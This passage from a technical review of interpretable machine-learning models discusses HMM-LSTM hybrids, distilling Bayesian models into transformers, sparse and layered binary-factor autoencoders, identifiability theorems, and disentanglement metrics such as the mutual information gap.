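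On Shakespeare, joint training beats sequential training at every LSTM size. On Linux, it does worse than the sequential hybrid at every size and worse than the plain LSTM at sizes 10 and 20. On the Penn Treebank, it helps a 5-dimensional LSTM and slightly hurts a 20-dimensional one. Krakovna and Doshi-Velez suggest that joint training is more useful on small data sets. The Shakespeare scores are consistent with this explanation. At size 20, the plain LSTM scores −1.83 on training text and −2.03 on validation text, while the joint hybrid scores −1.88 and −1.97. The hybrid fits the training text less closely but generalises better, as we would expect if the Markov part reduces estimation error. Three data sets are too few to separate the effect of data set size from the effect of the kind of text.

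Comparing models with equal LSTM sizes also favours the hybrid, because U adds parameters. Shakespeare has 65 distinct characters, so 10 Markov states add 650 parameters to a 5-dimensional LSTM that has 865. Krakovna acknowledges this and says that a hybrid and an LSTM with the same number of parameters perform similarly. The closest matches slightly favour the LSTM:

| Text | LSTM alone | Sequential hybrid |
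|---|---|---|
| Shakespeare | 2,130 parameters, −2.23 | 2,165 parameters, −2.26 |
| Linux | 4,845 parameters, −2.03 | 4,830 parameters, −2.07 |
| Penn Treebank | 1,830 parameters, −1.99 | 1,715 parameters, −2.06 |

These counts also leave out the Markov model's own tables. The joint hybrid on Shakespeare is the best case for the combination, since it reaches −2.21 with 1,515 listed parameters, or about 2,265 if we add its tables. That roughly matches the LSTM with 2,130. (The listed counts for joint hybrids with LSTM sizes 10 and 20 imply 20 Markov states, although the thesis gives 10. Against 20-state sequential hybrids of those sizes, joint training still wins on Shakespeare and loses on the other two texts.)

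### When the two parts complement each other

The comparison is fairer on artificial data, where the hybrid has 275 listed parameters and the LSTM has 265. Krakovna generated sequences from a five-state Markov model with seven binary observations per step, plus a yes-or-no label to predict. When the label depended only on the hidden state, the Markov model scored −0.47, the LSTM −0.51 and the sequential hybrid −0.48. When it depended only on the observations, the Markov model scored −0.59, and the LSTM and hybrid both scored −0.53. When it depended on both, the Markov model and LSTM both scored −0.56, and the hybrid scored −0.53. The Markov model and LSTM can therefore contribute different information to the hybrid, although Krakovna chose the strengths of these dependences after looking for cases where the two models differed.

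Results on heartbeat detection were less consistent, and the hybrid sometimes did worse on new data than the better of its two components. Krakovna and Doshi-Velez report that for one patient, with continuous measurements, the Markov model scored −0.34, the LSTM −0.63 and the hybrid −0.33. When the measurements were reduced to binary features, the Markov model fell to −0.68, while a 10-dimensional LSTM rose to −0.33 and the hybrid, at −0.39, was worse than the LSTM. On binary data from several patients, a hybrid with a 10-dimensional LSTM scored −0.61, slightly worse than the Markov model alone.

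### Reading the states

To show what the Markov model and the LSTM had learned, Krakovna and Doshi-Velez coloured the training text by its most relevant Markov state. They also grouped the LSTM's vectors into 10 clusters and coloured the same text by cluster. On Shakespeare, one Markov state marked spaces, another punctuation and the ends of words, and a third some vowels. On Linux code, the Markov states separated comments and indentation from other spaces, while the LSTM clusters separated opening brackets from closing ones.

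This is weak evidence of readability, because the researchers interpreted the colours themselves, without a user study, and a reader can already see spaces and punctuation in the text. Colouring also doesn't measure how much the prediction depends on a state. An intervention could measure this, for example by changing p_t by hand and observing how the next-character probabilities change.

Krakovna also found no clear evidence that the hybrid's LSTM was simpler. She fitted decision trees that predicted each LSTM dimension from the 10 preceding characters, expecting smaller trees for the hybrid. For 10-dimensional LSTMs and 10 Markov states, the average number of nodes fell from 19.2 to 17.8 on Shakespeare but rose from 17.2 to 18.8 on Linux. She judged none of the differences significant.

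*Optimizing for Interpretability in Deep Neural Networks with Tree Regularization* (Wu, Parbhoo and colleagues, including Doshi-Velez, 2019) tries to make the neural network itself easier to interpret. A recurrent network again corrects a Markov model's errors, but training penalises it if a decision tree needs many steps to imitate its output. Fitting a tree has no useful gradient, so a second, small network learns to estimate the average number of steps, and training uses the gradient of that estimate. One test used artificial data whose label was 1 only when a certain state and a certain observation were both on. The tree fitted to a strongly penalised recurrent network was small and had exactly that rule. The hybrid came close to its best accuracy with about five decision-tree steps per prediction.

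*Interpretable time series analysis with Gumbel dynamics* (2025) replaces hard switches between discrete states with the softened samples described earlier, which allow gradual transitions. It notes the limitation that a more expressive model can be less interpretable.

A large network may not need a separate Markov model to compute its belief state. In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave six open language models sequences of 20,000 letters generated by 40 hidden Markov models. They fitted a linear map from the network's vectors to the true belief state at 1,000 positions late in each sequence and tested it on 4,000 others. At the best layer, the map explained between 83% and 99% of the variance, but it explained very little after they shuffled the belief states. Replacing the belief encoded in the vectors with an unrelated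 one made the predictions much worse, so the networks were using this information. This fits with the shrinking gains in 2016, since a better network leaves less for the Markov model to add. But Balcells and colleagues knew the true states because they had generated the data, and nobody knows the true hidden states for Shakespeare's text.

### Distilling a Bayesian model into a network

*More accurate behavioral predictions with hybrid Bayesian-connectionist models* (Lake, Jagadish and Jiang, 2026) uses a Bayesian model to train a neural network, then makes predictions with the network alone. ("Connectionist" is an older word for neural-network models of the mind.) The network is meant to predict how people answer questions about new concepts, so it has to reproduce their mistakes to be accurate.

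One of their four tasks is the number game. People see a few numbers between 1 and 100 that a hidden program produced, and judge whether it would also produce others. The Bayesian model, by Joshua Tenenbaum, has 5,084 hypotheses, each a set of numbers such as "even", "multiples of 6" or "20 to 45". It assumes the program picks numbers uniformly from the set, so each number in the set has a likelihood of one over the set's size. Suppose the numbers are 66 and 78. "Multiples of 6" has 16 members and "even" has 50, so the data are (50/16)², or about 9.8, times as probable under "multiples of 6" as under "even". The posterior probabilities of the two hypotheses are 0.53 and 0.05, respectively. To predict whether the program would produce another number, the model adds up the posterior probabilities of the hypotheses that contain it.

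To distil this model, a program repeatedly draws a hypothesis from the prior, draws a few numbers from the hypothesis, and picks another number as the question. The network receives the numbers and the question, but not the hypothesis, and learns to predict the answer. Different hypotheses can produce the same numbers, and among examples with the same numbers, each hypothesis occurs in proportion to its posterior probability. The prediction with the lowest expected loss is therefore the Bayesian one, so the network can learn it without anyone computing a posterior. After 100,000 such examples, a 30-million-parameter transformer (the type of network behind current language models) made predictions that correlated at 0.997 with the Bayesian model's on held-out sets of numbers.

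In the second stage, the same network trains on people's answers. For the number game, Lake and colleagues used 178 sets of numbers for training, 26 for choosing when to stop and 51 for the final test. This stage doesn't constrain the network to follow the original prior or Bayes' theorem. The researchers keep the weights that best predict people's answers on the 26 validation sets, so how far the network moves from the Bayesian model depends on the behavioural data.

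### Accuracy against both parents

The hybrid is based on two models, the Bayesian model and a network with the same architecture that is trained only on people's answers. The table gives the total log-likelihood of held-out human answers, so higher (less negative) is better.

| Task | Bayesian model | Distilled network, not tuned | Network trained on behaviour only | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
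| Number game | −31,333 | −31,436 | −31,465 | −28,158 |
| Logical rules about sets of objects | −79,023 | −77,250 | −106,926 | −69,424 |
| Categories of simple shapes | −5,554 | −5,601 | −5,925 | −5,261 |
| Instructions in invented words | – | −466 | −1,654 | −344 |

The hybrid performs best on every task. On the number game, its predictions correlate at 0.81 with the proportion of people who answered yes, compared with 0.66 for the Bayesian model and 0.54 for the network trained only on behaviour.

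Part of this advantage comes from fitting a flexible model to behaviour. Lake and colleagues checked this by tuning the Bayesian model too. Adjusting only the prior didn't help (−31,419), but giving each hypothesis its own adjustable distribution over numbers achieved about 82% of the hybrid's gain, raising the score to −28,737. That version keeps a Bayesian structure but has 518,569 parameters, and a hypothesis that began as "even" can end up with any distribution, so its label may no longer be accurate.

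The hybrid's gains also held for people and concepts not used in tuning. In each of five runs, tuning improved the log-likelihood by at least 482 on 11 logical concepts absent from the tuning data. A network tuned on one study of shape categories predicted the participants of another study, six years later, almost as well as a network tuned on the later study (−5,331 against −5,299).

The hybrid's errors only partly resemble human errors. On the invented-word task, 24% of people's errors followed a pattern of mapping each word to one colour, compared with 44% of the hybrid's and 10% of the untuned network's. Keeping colours in the same order as the words accounted for 23% of people's relevant errors but only 7% of the hybrid's.

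### Reading the network back as hypotheses

The tuned network is as opaque as any other transformer, so Lake and colleagues approximate its answers with a weighted mixture of the original hypotheses. For a question x, the approximation is

f_sparse(x) = (1 − γ) Σ_h w_h 1[h contains x] + γ × 0.5.

The bracket is 1 if hypothesis h contains x and 0 otherwise. The weights w_h are positive and add up to 1, and γ accounts for random guessing. A program chooses w and γ to minimise

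average over questions of KL(f_net(x) ‖ f_sparse(x)) + η H(w).

The first term measures how far the mixture's answers are from the network's. The second is the entropy of the weights, −Σ w_h log w_h, which is zero when one hypothesis has all the weight and log n when n hypotheses share it equally. With η = 0.005, going from one hypothesis to two equal ones adds about 0.0035 to the objective, so the second hypothesis must reduce the first term by more than that.

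For the numbers 8, 80 and 48, the Bayesian model gives "multiples of 8" a probability of 0.89. The mixture fitted to the tuned network gives 0.26 to "multiples of 8", 0.24 to "ending in 8" and 0.17 to "even". Ignoring guessing, these three hypotheses contribute 0.43 to the probability of a yes for 24 and 0.41 for 18. The Bayesian model would give at least 0.89 for 24 and at most 0.11 for 18. The mixture shows why the tuned network gives similar answers for the two numbers. Its weights aren't posterior probabilities, though, because 80 doesn't end in 8 and Bayes' theorem would rule out "ending in 8".

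The same method showed that, across many sets of numbers, tuning increased the influence of "even", "odd" and "ending in n" and reduced that of powers. On the logical task, the best-fitting rules became shorter by an average of 2.2 operations. These comparisons suggest that people rely on simpler rules than the Bayesian models assume.

To test the method, Lake and colleagues gave the distilled network 1,600 artificial sets of numbers with known hypotheses, and counted a success when the right hypothesis received the largest weight. They had first removed sets that were too ambiguous for the Bayesian model. The method recovered 97.1% of the mathematical hypotheses but only 1.9% of the intervals. They expected the low figure for intervals because neighbouring intervals such as "20 to 45" and "20 to 46" give almost identical answers. On the logical task the method recovered 99.2%, but it chose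 only from the fairly simple rules in the test, not from the unlimited set the grammar can generate.

These tests used the network before it was tuned on people's answers, when its behaviour still closely matched a mixture of the listed hypotheses. Tuning can introduce rules that aren't on the list, and Lake and colleagues warn that the method may miss them. If people favoured numbers that "feel random", the program would have to express this through the listed hypotheses or count it as guessing. The 97.1% therefore doesn't measure how reliable the explanations are for the tuned network, which predicts people's answers best.

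## Sparse factors inside variational autoencoders

In Krakovna's hybrids, the neural network runs alongside the readable model. A variational autoencoder can instead place its network between the factors and the data, so that everything in the output must come from the factors. The standard version uses a dense vector of factors, but researchers have built variants in which most factors are off, only certain factors can affect each feature of the data, or binary factors are stacked in several layers.

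### A switch for each factor

Chatzis (2014), in *Indian Buffet Process Deep Generative Models for Semi-Supervised Classification*, splits each factor into a switch and a strength, as in the spike-and-slab prior. For factor k, the prior is

z_k = b_k r_k, with r_k ~ N(0, 1), b_k ~ Bernoulli(π_k) and π_k = v_1 × v_2 × … × v_k.

Each v comes from Beta(α, 1), which has mean α/(α + 1). With α = 3, the factors are on with average probabilities of 0.75, 0.56, 0.42 and so on, and these infinitely many probabilities add up to 3. This is the Indian buffet process with the dishes sorted by popularity. The 20th factor is on in only 0.3% of examples on average, so a program can cut the list off without losing much. Chatzis cuts it off at 50 factors.

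The encoder outputs a mean and standard deviation for each strength and a probability for each switch. For the switches, the training method amounts to using the unbiased (h − p) × L estimate described earlier, with a correction term that reduces its variance.

Chatzis tested the model on image classification with labels for only 1% of the training images, and compared it with M2, a similar variational autoencoder without the switches. Each model has one version with ordinary layers and another that adds an external memory. The table gives test error rates, averaged over 50 random choices of the labelled images.

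| Images | M2 | With switches | M2, memory | With switches, memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 8.10% | 7.85% | 8.04% | 7.45% |
| Rotated digits | 38.80% | 32.82% | 37.29% | 32.80% |
| Digits on background images | 16.16% | 8.99% | 9.08% | 7.94% |
| Digits on random noise | 12.34% | 7.78% | 7.87% | 6.85% |
| Rotated digits on background images | 12.69% | 8.03% | 8.42% | 7.95% |
| NORB (photographs of toys) | 18.02% | 15.14% | 15.57% | 14.88% |

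The switches reduce the error in every comparison, but the size of the reduction depends on the rest of the network. On background images, the reduction falls from 7.2 points to 1.1 when both models have the memory. Both methods also do far better on rotated digits with a background than on rotated digits alone, which is odd because a background should make the task harder.

Only the first 10 to 12 of the 50 factors had a high probability of being active, partly because the prior favours factors near the front of the list. Chatzis doesn't describe what the active factors represent, so the experiment shows that a neural decoder can work with few factors, but not that people can interpret them.

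### Searching for the factors

Mittal, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Bayesian Beta-Bernoulli Process Sparse Coding with Deep Neural Networks*, remove the strengths and the encoder. Singh, Ling and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Structured Variational Autoencoders for the Beta-Bernoulli Process*, had already paired this kind of prior with an autoencoder, and Mittal, Sajda and Paisley (2020), in *Deep Bayesian Nonparametric Factor Analysis*, had published preliminary results for a related model. The 2023 version for real-valued data generates an example in four steps:

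1. Draw each factor's probability π_k from Beta(αγ/K, α(1 − γ/K)).
2. Switch each factor on with probability π_k, giving a binary vector z.
3. Draw a scale λ from a normal distribution with mean 0.
4. Pass z through a neural network f and draw the data from a normal distribution around λf(z).

The mean of π_k is γ/K, so an example has γ active factors on average. The scale λ lets a faint image and a bright copy of it have the same code. Without λ, some factors in a binary code would have to record brightness.

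To infer z, a program starts with every factor off. It tries switching on each factor separately, keeps the one that most improves the score, and repeats until no factor helps. The score is the log-likelihood of the data plus the expected log-probability of the code under the prior. If a factor is on in about 2% of examples, switching it on lowers the prior term by log(0.98/0.02), or about 3.9, so it must raise the log-likelihood by more than that to improve the score. With 50 factors and five active, the search takes 285 evaluations, compared with about 10¹⁵ for trying every combination. It can miss a pair of factors that improve the score only when both are on.

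After coding a batch of examples, the program updates its estimate of each π_k from how often factor k was on, then adjusts the decoder by gradient descent. Rarely used factors incur a larger penalty and tend to disappear. The search avoids errors from a badly trained encoder, but it returns a single code with no probabilities, so it can only classify a film as horror or not, whereas the small film model could give a 92% chance that it was horror.

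The table shows held-out reconstruction error, where lower is better, and a sparsity score from 0 (fully dense) to 1 (most sparse). With 100 binary factors, a code with four factors on would score 0.89, and one with 25 on would score 0.56. The first row compares the model with a Gumbel-softmax autoencoder, which also has discrete factors, and uses a different error measure from the other rows. The other rows compare the model with an ordinary variational autoencoder.

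| Images | Error, autoencoder | Error, sparse code | Sparsity, autoencoder | Sparsity, sparse code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black-and-white digits | 81.55 | 82.16 | 0.40 | 0.93 |
| Grey digits | 16.94 | 8.51 | 0.83 | 0.86 |
| Grey digits, random brightness | 32.92 | 9.18 | 0.72 | 0.86 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 79.15 | 75.88 | 0.81 | 0.96 |

The first row is the fairest test of sparsity, because neither model has a scale variable. Making the code much sparser raises the error by less than 1%. In the other rows, only the sparse model can adjust for brightness, and its advantage is largest where brightness varies most. An ordinary autoencoder with its own λ might eliminate much of that advantage.

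Mittal and colleagues didn't test whether people understand the factors, and the neural decoder makes them harder to interpret than those of the original film model. In that model, switching on "horror" adds the same row of weights to any film's ratings. With a neural decoder, a factor's effect depends on which other factors are on, so no single row of weights describes it. The code is still short, but a person has to try many combinations of factors to learn what one of them does.

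### Why equally good models can have different factors

Suppose a dense model describes each film by how frightening and how funny it is, and both scores are independent draws from a standard normal distribution. Ana's rating is 2 × frightening + 1 × funny, plus noise. Now define two new factors by rotating the old ones through 45 degrees:

u = (frightening + funny)/√2 and v = (frightening − funny)/√2.

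The factors u and v are also independent and standard normal, and Ana's rating is 2.12u + 0.71v. A film with a frightening score of 1 and a funny score of 0 has u = v = 0.71, and both formulas predict a rating of 2. Every other viewer's formula can be rewritten in the same way. The two models therefore give the same probability to any set of ratings, so no amount of data can show which factors are right.

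A model is identifiable if different parameter settings always give different distributions of data. Researchers usually ignore harmless differences, such as the order of the factors. The dense film model isn't identifiable, and replacing its weights with a neural decoder makes the problem worse, because the first layer of the network can undo a rotation of the factors and later layers can undo curved transformations too.

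*Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2018) proves a general version of this for any model with at least two independent, continuous factors. The proof constructs a second model with the same distribution of data, in which changing one of the original factors changes all of the new ones. A method that uses only the data can't distinguish the two models, so if its representation is disentangled for one (each dimension tracks one factor), it is entangled for the other. Locatello's thesis, *Enforcing and Discovering Structure in Machine Learning* (2021), expresses this entanglement as every new factor having a non-zero derivative with respect to every old one.

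The theorem places no restrictions on the decoder or the data. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) points out that real data may have structure that a method can exploit. To do so, the method needs an assumption that restricts the possible models and that the data satisfy. Locatello and colleagues also trained many existing methods and found no apparent way to identify the well-disentangled models without labels. More disentangled representations also did not seem to reduce the number of examples needed for later tasks.

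The theorem doesn't cover binary factors because they aren't continuous, and rotating a vector of zeros and ones rarely gives another such vector. But binary factors can have a similar problem. Suppose "horror" and "comedy" are independent and each is on for half of all films. Replacing "comedy" with "exactly one of horror and comedy" gives a new pair that is also independent, with each factor on half the time, and a neural decoder can easily convert it back. But if each genre is on for only a quarter of films, the new factor is on for 75% of horror films and 25% of the rest. The new pair is no longer independent, so a model with independent factors can't use it without fitting the data worse. Sparsity helps in this example, but neither Chatzis nor Mittal and colleagues prove that their factors are identifiable.

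### Limiting which factors each feature can use

In *Identifiable Deep Generative Models via Sparse Decoding*, Moran, Sridhar and colleagues (2022) keep the factors dense but make the links between factors and features sparse. Their model, the sparse VAE, suits tables in which each column has a fixed meaning, such as the ratings of one film or the count of one word.

To apply it to films, we turn the first section's example round. Each viewer is now an example, described by four real-valued tastes, and each film is a feature. The film's row of genres becomes a mask that determines which tastes can affect its rating. If z_i holds viewer i's tastes and w_j is film j's mask, the rating is

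x_ij ~ N(f(w_j ⊙ z_i)_j, σ_j²),

where ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry and f is a neural network with one output per film. Take a viewer with tastes of (1.2, −0.4, 0.5, 0.9) for horror, comedy, space and romance. The film about a monster on a space station has the mask (1, 0, 1, 0), so the network receives (1.2, 0, 0.5, 0) when it predicts that rating. It can combine horror and space in any way it likes, but the viewer's taste for comedy can't affect the result.

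The model learns the masks, whose entries can be any real number. Each entry has a spike-and-slab lasso prior, which is a mixture of two Laplace distributions called the spike and the slab. A Laplace distribution has density (λ/2) exp(−λ|w|), which peaks sharply at zero. The spike has a large λ, so its values are negligible, while the slab has a small λ and allows large values. A binary variable determines which of the two applies to each entry, and each factor k has its own probability η_k of using the slab. Some tastes can therefore affect many films and others only a few. With suitable constants, the binary variables follow the finite version of the Indian buffet process.

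Suppose λ is 20 for the spike and 1 for the slab, and η_k = 0.2. By Bayes' theorem, a mask entry of 0.05 has a 3% probability of coming from the slab, and an entry of 0.5 has a 99.4% probability. Training penalises the size of each entry at a rate equal to the average of the two λ values, weighted by these probabilities. The rate is about 19.4 for the small entry and 1.1 for the large one. This pushes small entries to zero and leaves large ones almost unchanged. An ordinary lasso penalty uses the same rate for both.

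Training alternates between computing these probabilities and taking gradient steps on everything else, with the usual encoder and ELBO. The main drawback is that training is slow, because every feature has its own masked input. A data set with 300 films needs 300 passes through the decoder at each step instead of one.

### Results for the sparse VAE

Moran and colleagues first generated data with seven features from two known factors that had a correlation of 0.6. Three of the features depended nonlinearly on the factors, through the terms 3z₁², 6 sin z₂ and 7z₁z₂. The sparse VAE started with five factors, set the mask columns for the three unnecessary ones to zero, and recovered both true factors. An ordinary VAE recovered the second factor fairly well but not the first. When the researchers varied the correlation from 0 to 0.8, with 25 data sets at each setting, the sparse VAE always had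 the better disentanglement score, although its score began to fall once the correlation passed 0.4.

The sparse VAE also predicted better on real data. Its held-out loss on film ratings was 170.9, against 175.9 for the ordinary autoencoder and 198.6 for non-negative matrix factorization, an older linear method with readable factors. On word counts from computer science abstracts, its loss was 245.0, against 252.6 for the best alternative. A wide enough dense decoder could learn to ignore irrelevant factors without masks, so the masks probably reduce estimation error by making this easier to learn from limited data.

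Moran and colleagues also changed the correlations between factors after training, expecting the sparse VAE to handle this better. It had the lowest loss at every level of change. But from the smallest change to the largest, its loss rose by 3.8 (from 48.6 to 52.4), as did the ordinary autoencoder's (from 50.8 to 54.6). The comparison therefore doesn't show that the sparse VAE is less sensitive to the change.

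To interpret the factors, Moran and colleagues looked at the features with the largest mask entries. One film factor had *The Fifth Element*, *Alien*, *Gattaca* and *Aliens* at the top, and another had animated films for children. The text factors are harder to name. The researchers describe one as being about neural networks, and its top words are "given", "network", "method", "bayesian" and "neural". The linear method also found interpretable factors, so the sparse VAE's main advantage on these two data sets is better prediction.

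### Anchor features

Moran and colleagues prove that their model is identifiable if every factor has at least two anchor features, which depend on that factor and no other. An anchor for horror would be a film whose ratings depend only on how much people like horror. Both anchors must respond to the factor in the same way. The proof does not require knowing in advance which features are anchors, and it allows the factors to be correlated.

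Suppose the tastes for horror and comedy each have a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.6. Films H1 and H2 depend only on horror, and C1 and C2 only on comedy, all with a weight of 1. A fifth film, M, has a weight of 0.4 on each taste. The covariances with H1 are then:

| H2 | C1 | C2 | M |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.64 |

H1 varies most closely with H2, and C1 with C2, so a program with enough ratings could find the pairs without labels. Each pair then gives noisy measurements of a single taste. Rotating the two tastes would make H1 depend on both new factors, so it would no longer be an anchor. The condition thus avoids Locatello's theorem, which allows a decoder in which every feature depends on every factor.

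Two more conditions make the covariances reliable. First, no other feature can respond so strongly that it hides a pair. A film with a weight of 3 on horror would do this, because its covariance with H1 would be 3. Second, each factor's variance must exceed its covariance with every other factor. Moran and colleagues give the example of a collection of news articles in which every article about sport also discusses politics, and vice versa. The words for the two topics would then vary together so closely that nothing in the data could distinguish the topics.

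The theorem fixes each factor only up to an invertible change of scale. If a viewer's true taste for horror is t, the model may return −2t or a curved function of t, but not a mixture of horror and comedy. A reader can therefore compare viewers on the factor, but can't assume that a viewer who scores 2 likes horror twice as much as one who scores 1, or that a high score means the viewer likes horror.

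All of this assumes infinite data and a program that finds the best solution. Moran and colleagues say they have no such guarantee for their training method, which relies on the prior to find sparse masks and does not examine the covariances directly.

### Several layers of binary factors

*Deep Discrete Encoders* is a 2025 paper by Seunghyun Lee and Yuqi Gu that returns to on-or-off factors and arranges them in layers. Lee and Gu (2025), in *Deep Discrete Encoders*, generate the smallest layer first, with independent factors. Each factor in the next layer is then on with probability

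logistic(β₀ + Σ_l β_l A_l),

where A_l is the state of factor l in the layer above and the logistic function turns any number into a probability. The lowest layer of factors generates the data in the same way, with the final function chosen to suit pixels, word counts or measurements. Most of the coefficients are exactly zero, and a binary link matrix for each pair of layers records which ones aren't.

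For example, a topic such as "space" might have β₀ = −2 and a coefficient of 3 on the broader factor "technology". The topic then has a 12% chance of being on when "technology" is off and a 73% chance when "technology" is on. If the word "orbit" has β₀ = −3 and a coefficient of 2.5 on "space", switching "space" on raises the word's expected count per document from 0.05 to 0.61.

Each step of the model is a small regression that a person can read, and stacking layers of random binary variables makes the model flexible. It has no neural decoder in the usual sense. It resembles the deep belief networks of 2006, but those had dense connections and many more factors.

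In *Bayesian Pyramids*, Gu and Dunson (2021) had introduced a similar model for categorical data, such as DNA letters. They inferred it with Gibbs sampling and proved it identifiable if every factor has three pure children, meaning variables in the layer below that depend on that factor alone. Under this condition, each layer can be at most a third as large as the one below it. They report that using the factors to classify splice junctions, which are boundaries between segments of a gene, gave accuracy comparable to that of a tuned neural network.

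### Why three children are enough

Suppose a factor is on for half of all documents, and each of two words appears in 90% of the documents with the factor and 10% of those without it. Each word appears in half of the documents, and the two appear together in 41%. Now suppose the first word appears exactly when the factor is on, while the second appears in 82% of documents with the factor and 18% of those without. These frequencies are the same as before, so the frequencies of two words aren't enough to identify the factor.

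Adding a third word with the original 90–10 pattern rules out the rival model. The third word occurs together with each of the other two in 41% of documents. In the rival model, it would need the 82–18 pattern to occur with the first word that often, but it would then occur with the second in only 35% of documents.

Counting parameters gives the same answer. Two yes-or-no words have four combinations, so their distribution has three free numbers, while the model has five unknowns (one for the factor and two for each word). Three words have seven free numbers and seven unknowns. For larger models, the proofs arrange the probabilities of the data in a three-dimensional table and apply a theorem that such a table can have only one decomposition into simple parts. A two-dimensional table is a matrix, and its decomposition has the rotation problem.

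Once the data determine the distribution of the lowest layer of factors, the proof treats that layer as observed and repeats the argument for the layer above.

Lee and Gu weaken the requirement to two pure children for each factor, plus enough other children to distinguish every combination of factors. A third pure child for each factor is one way to meet the second condition. They also prove that, even without pure children, the model is identifiable for almost all values of its coefficients if the links in each layer contain two separate one-to-one matchings between factors and children, and each factor has at least one more child outside both. Both theorems assume that the number of factors in each layer is known.

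### Fitting the layers and testing them

The likelihood of a layered model has many local maxima, so Lee and Gu choose the starting point carefully. Their program removes noise from the data, inverts the final function to make the problem roughly linear, and finds a dense set of factors. It then searches for the rotation of those factors that makes the coefficients sparsest. The freedom to rotate the factors made the dense film model ambiguous, but here it lets the program pick a readable version. The program treats the resulting binary factors as data and repeats the process for the next layer.

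A second stage improves the estimate by sampling the binary factors, much as Gibbs sampling does, and updating the coefficients with a penalty that pushes small ones to zero. With 30 factors in one layer and 10 in the next, exact computation would need about 10¹² combinations for each example, while this method needs 40 draws. In theory, as the number of examples N grows, the error of the best solution to the penalised problem shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, and the probability that this solution recovers the right links approaches one. As with the sparse VAE, the program is not guaranteed to find that solution.

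Tests on artificial data show how much the theory does not settle. The data had five layers of factors and 486 measurements per example. Lee and Gu counted the share of links in each layer that the program correctly marked as present or absent.

| Links | 500 examples | 4,000 examples | 16,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data to layer 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Layer 1 to layer 2 | 81% | 97% | 98% |
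| Layer 2 to layer 3 | 77% | 88% | 92% |
| Layer 3 to layer 4 | 61% | 67% | 74% |
| Layer 4 to layer 5 | 60% | 62% | 64% |

The last row concerns only the 12 possible links between a layer of two factors and a layer of six. Uncertainty builds up with each layer, and even 16,000 examples aren't enough to recover these links reliably.

The researchers tested the model on real images of handwritten digits from 0 to 3, using only seven binary factors in two layers. A decision tree given these factors identified 92.6% of test digits, compared with 92.0% when given a variational autoencoder's representation and 90.6% when given a deep belief network's. The model reconstructed 79.9% of test pixels correctly, against 82.7% for the autoencoder. The seven factors therefore hold nearly all the information needed to tell the four digits apart, but somewhat less of the detail in each image. Testing on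 all ten digits would be harder.

The text experiment used 5,883 messages from 12 newsgroups and measured perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing between. Latent Dirichlet allocation is a standard topic model with continuous topic weights, and deep Poisson factor analysis is another model with layers of binary factors.

| Model | Factors | Test perplexity |
|---|---|---|
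| Latent Dirichlet allocation | 8 | 512 |
| Latent Dirichlet allocation | 256 | 515 |
| Deep Poisson factor analysis | 8 and 2 | 499 |
| Deep Poisson factor analysis | 128 and 64 | 232 |
| Deep discrete encoder | 8 and 2 | 398 |

Among models of equal size, the deep discrete encoder predicts best. But the larger binary model predicts far better, so restricting the model to ten factors loses a lot of accuracy here. Lee and Gu argue that the larger models are less interpretable, because their topics are less coherent and share more of their representative words.

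Their own eight topics share no representative words, but this follows from how they chose the words. A word represents a topic if its coefficient is largest for that topic, so no word can represent two topics. Their model did worse than deep Poisson factor analysis of the same size on coherence, which measures how often a topic's top words occur in the same documents.

### How realistic the conditions are

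Pure children are most plausible where someone designed the features. In educational testing, the factors are skills, the features are questions, and experts often specify in advance which skills each question needs. A test writer can include three questions that require only geometry. Lee and Gu apply their model to eighth-grade students' answers and response times on 29 mathematics questions.

In text, we can reasonably expect a few words to belong to only one topic, and topics can still share most of the vocabulary. The sparse VAE also requires two anchors to respond identically, which is harder to satisfy because one word is usually more common than another. This requirement may be stricter than necessary in practice. In Moran and colleagues' artificial data, the simplest features for the first factor were z₁ and 2z₁, which don't respond identically, but the model still recovered the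 factor.

Photographs are the worst fit for a model in which each feature depends on a fixed set of factors, because a given pixel may show an eye in one image and sky in the next. Moran and colleagues exclude images for this reason. Lee and Gu do model pixels, but only in small digits centred in the frame.

The conditions also describe the true process that generated the data, which nobody observes. Finding anchors in a fitted model doesn't show that the true process has them, because a sparsity penalty tends to produce anchors either way. Newsgroup messages also don't come from eight binary factors and a set of word rates. When the model is wrong, the theorems don't guarantee that the fitted factors correspond to anything in the world.

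When the conditions hold, identifiability means that two research groups with enough data and a good enough search would find the same factors, apart from permitted changes in order or scale. This matters for naming factors, because a name is of little use if the factor changes when someone retrains the model. Researchers can check this directly on real data by training the model several times and comparing the factors.

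The theorems don't guarantee that a factor corresponds to an idea people already have. A factor that affects only two unrelated films would satisfy the anchor condition, as long as the same viewers happened to like both. Lee and Gu labeled one of the eight newsgroup factors "location/names", which reads more like a description of a word list than a topic. They also chose the labels while looking at the true newsgroup categories, so the labels don't show how someone without those categories would have interpreted the factors.

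## Testing whether people understand the factors

The researchers who trained the models in the last section also named the factors. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Generative Models by Interactive Reconstruction*, Ross, Chen and colleagues (2021) tested whether other people could understand latent factors. Participants used sliders, one for each factor, to turn one generated image or curve into another. Participants who understand what the sliders do should succeed more often and with less effort. Before this study, researchers had mostly relied on disentanglement scores that involve no people, and Ross and colleagues knew of no work comparing those scores with human understanding.

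### Two scores that need the true factors

The mutual information between two variables is how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. It is zero when they are independent. A genre label that applies to half of all films has an uncertainty, or entropy, of one bit, so a variable that determines the label has one bit of mutual information with it.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Isolating Sources of Disentanglement in VAEs*, use this to define the mutual information gap (MIG). For each true factor v_k, a program finds the two dimensions of the representation that have the most mutual information with it, z_first and z_second, and computes

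MIG = (1/K) Σ_k [I(z_first; v_k) − I(z_second; v_k)] / H(v_k),

where K is the number of true factors and H(v_k) is the entropy of factor k. The score runs from 0 to 1. Subtracting the second dimension penalises representations that spread a factor over several dimensions or store it twice. For real-valued dimensions the program has to estimate the information, and *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* does this by sorting 10,000 values of each dimension into 20 bins.

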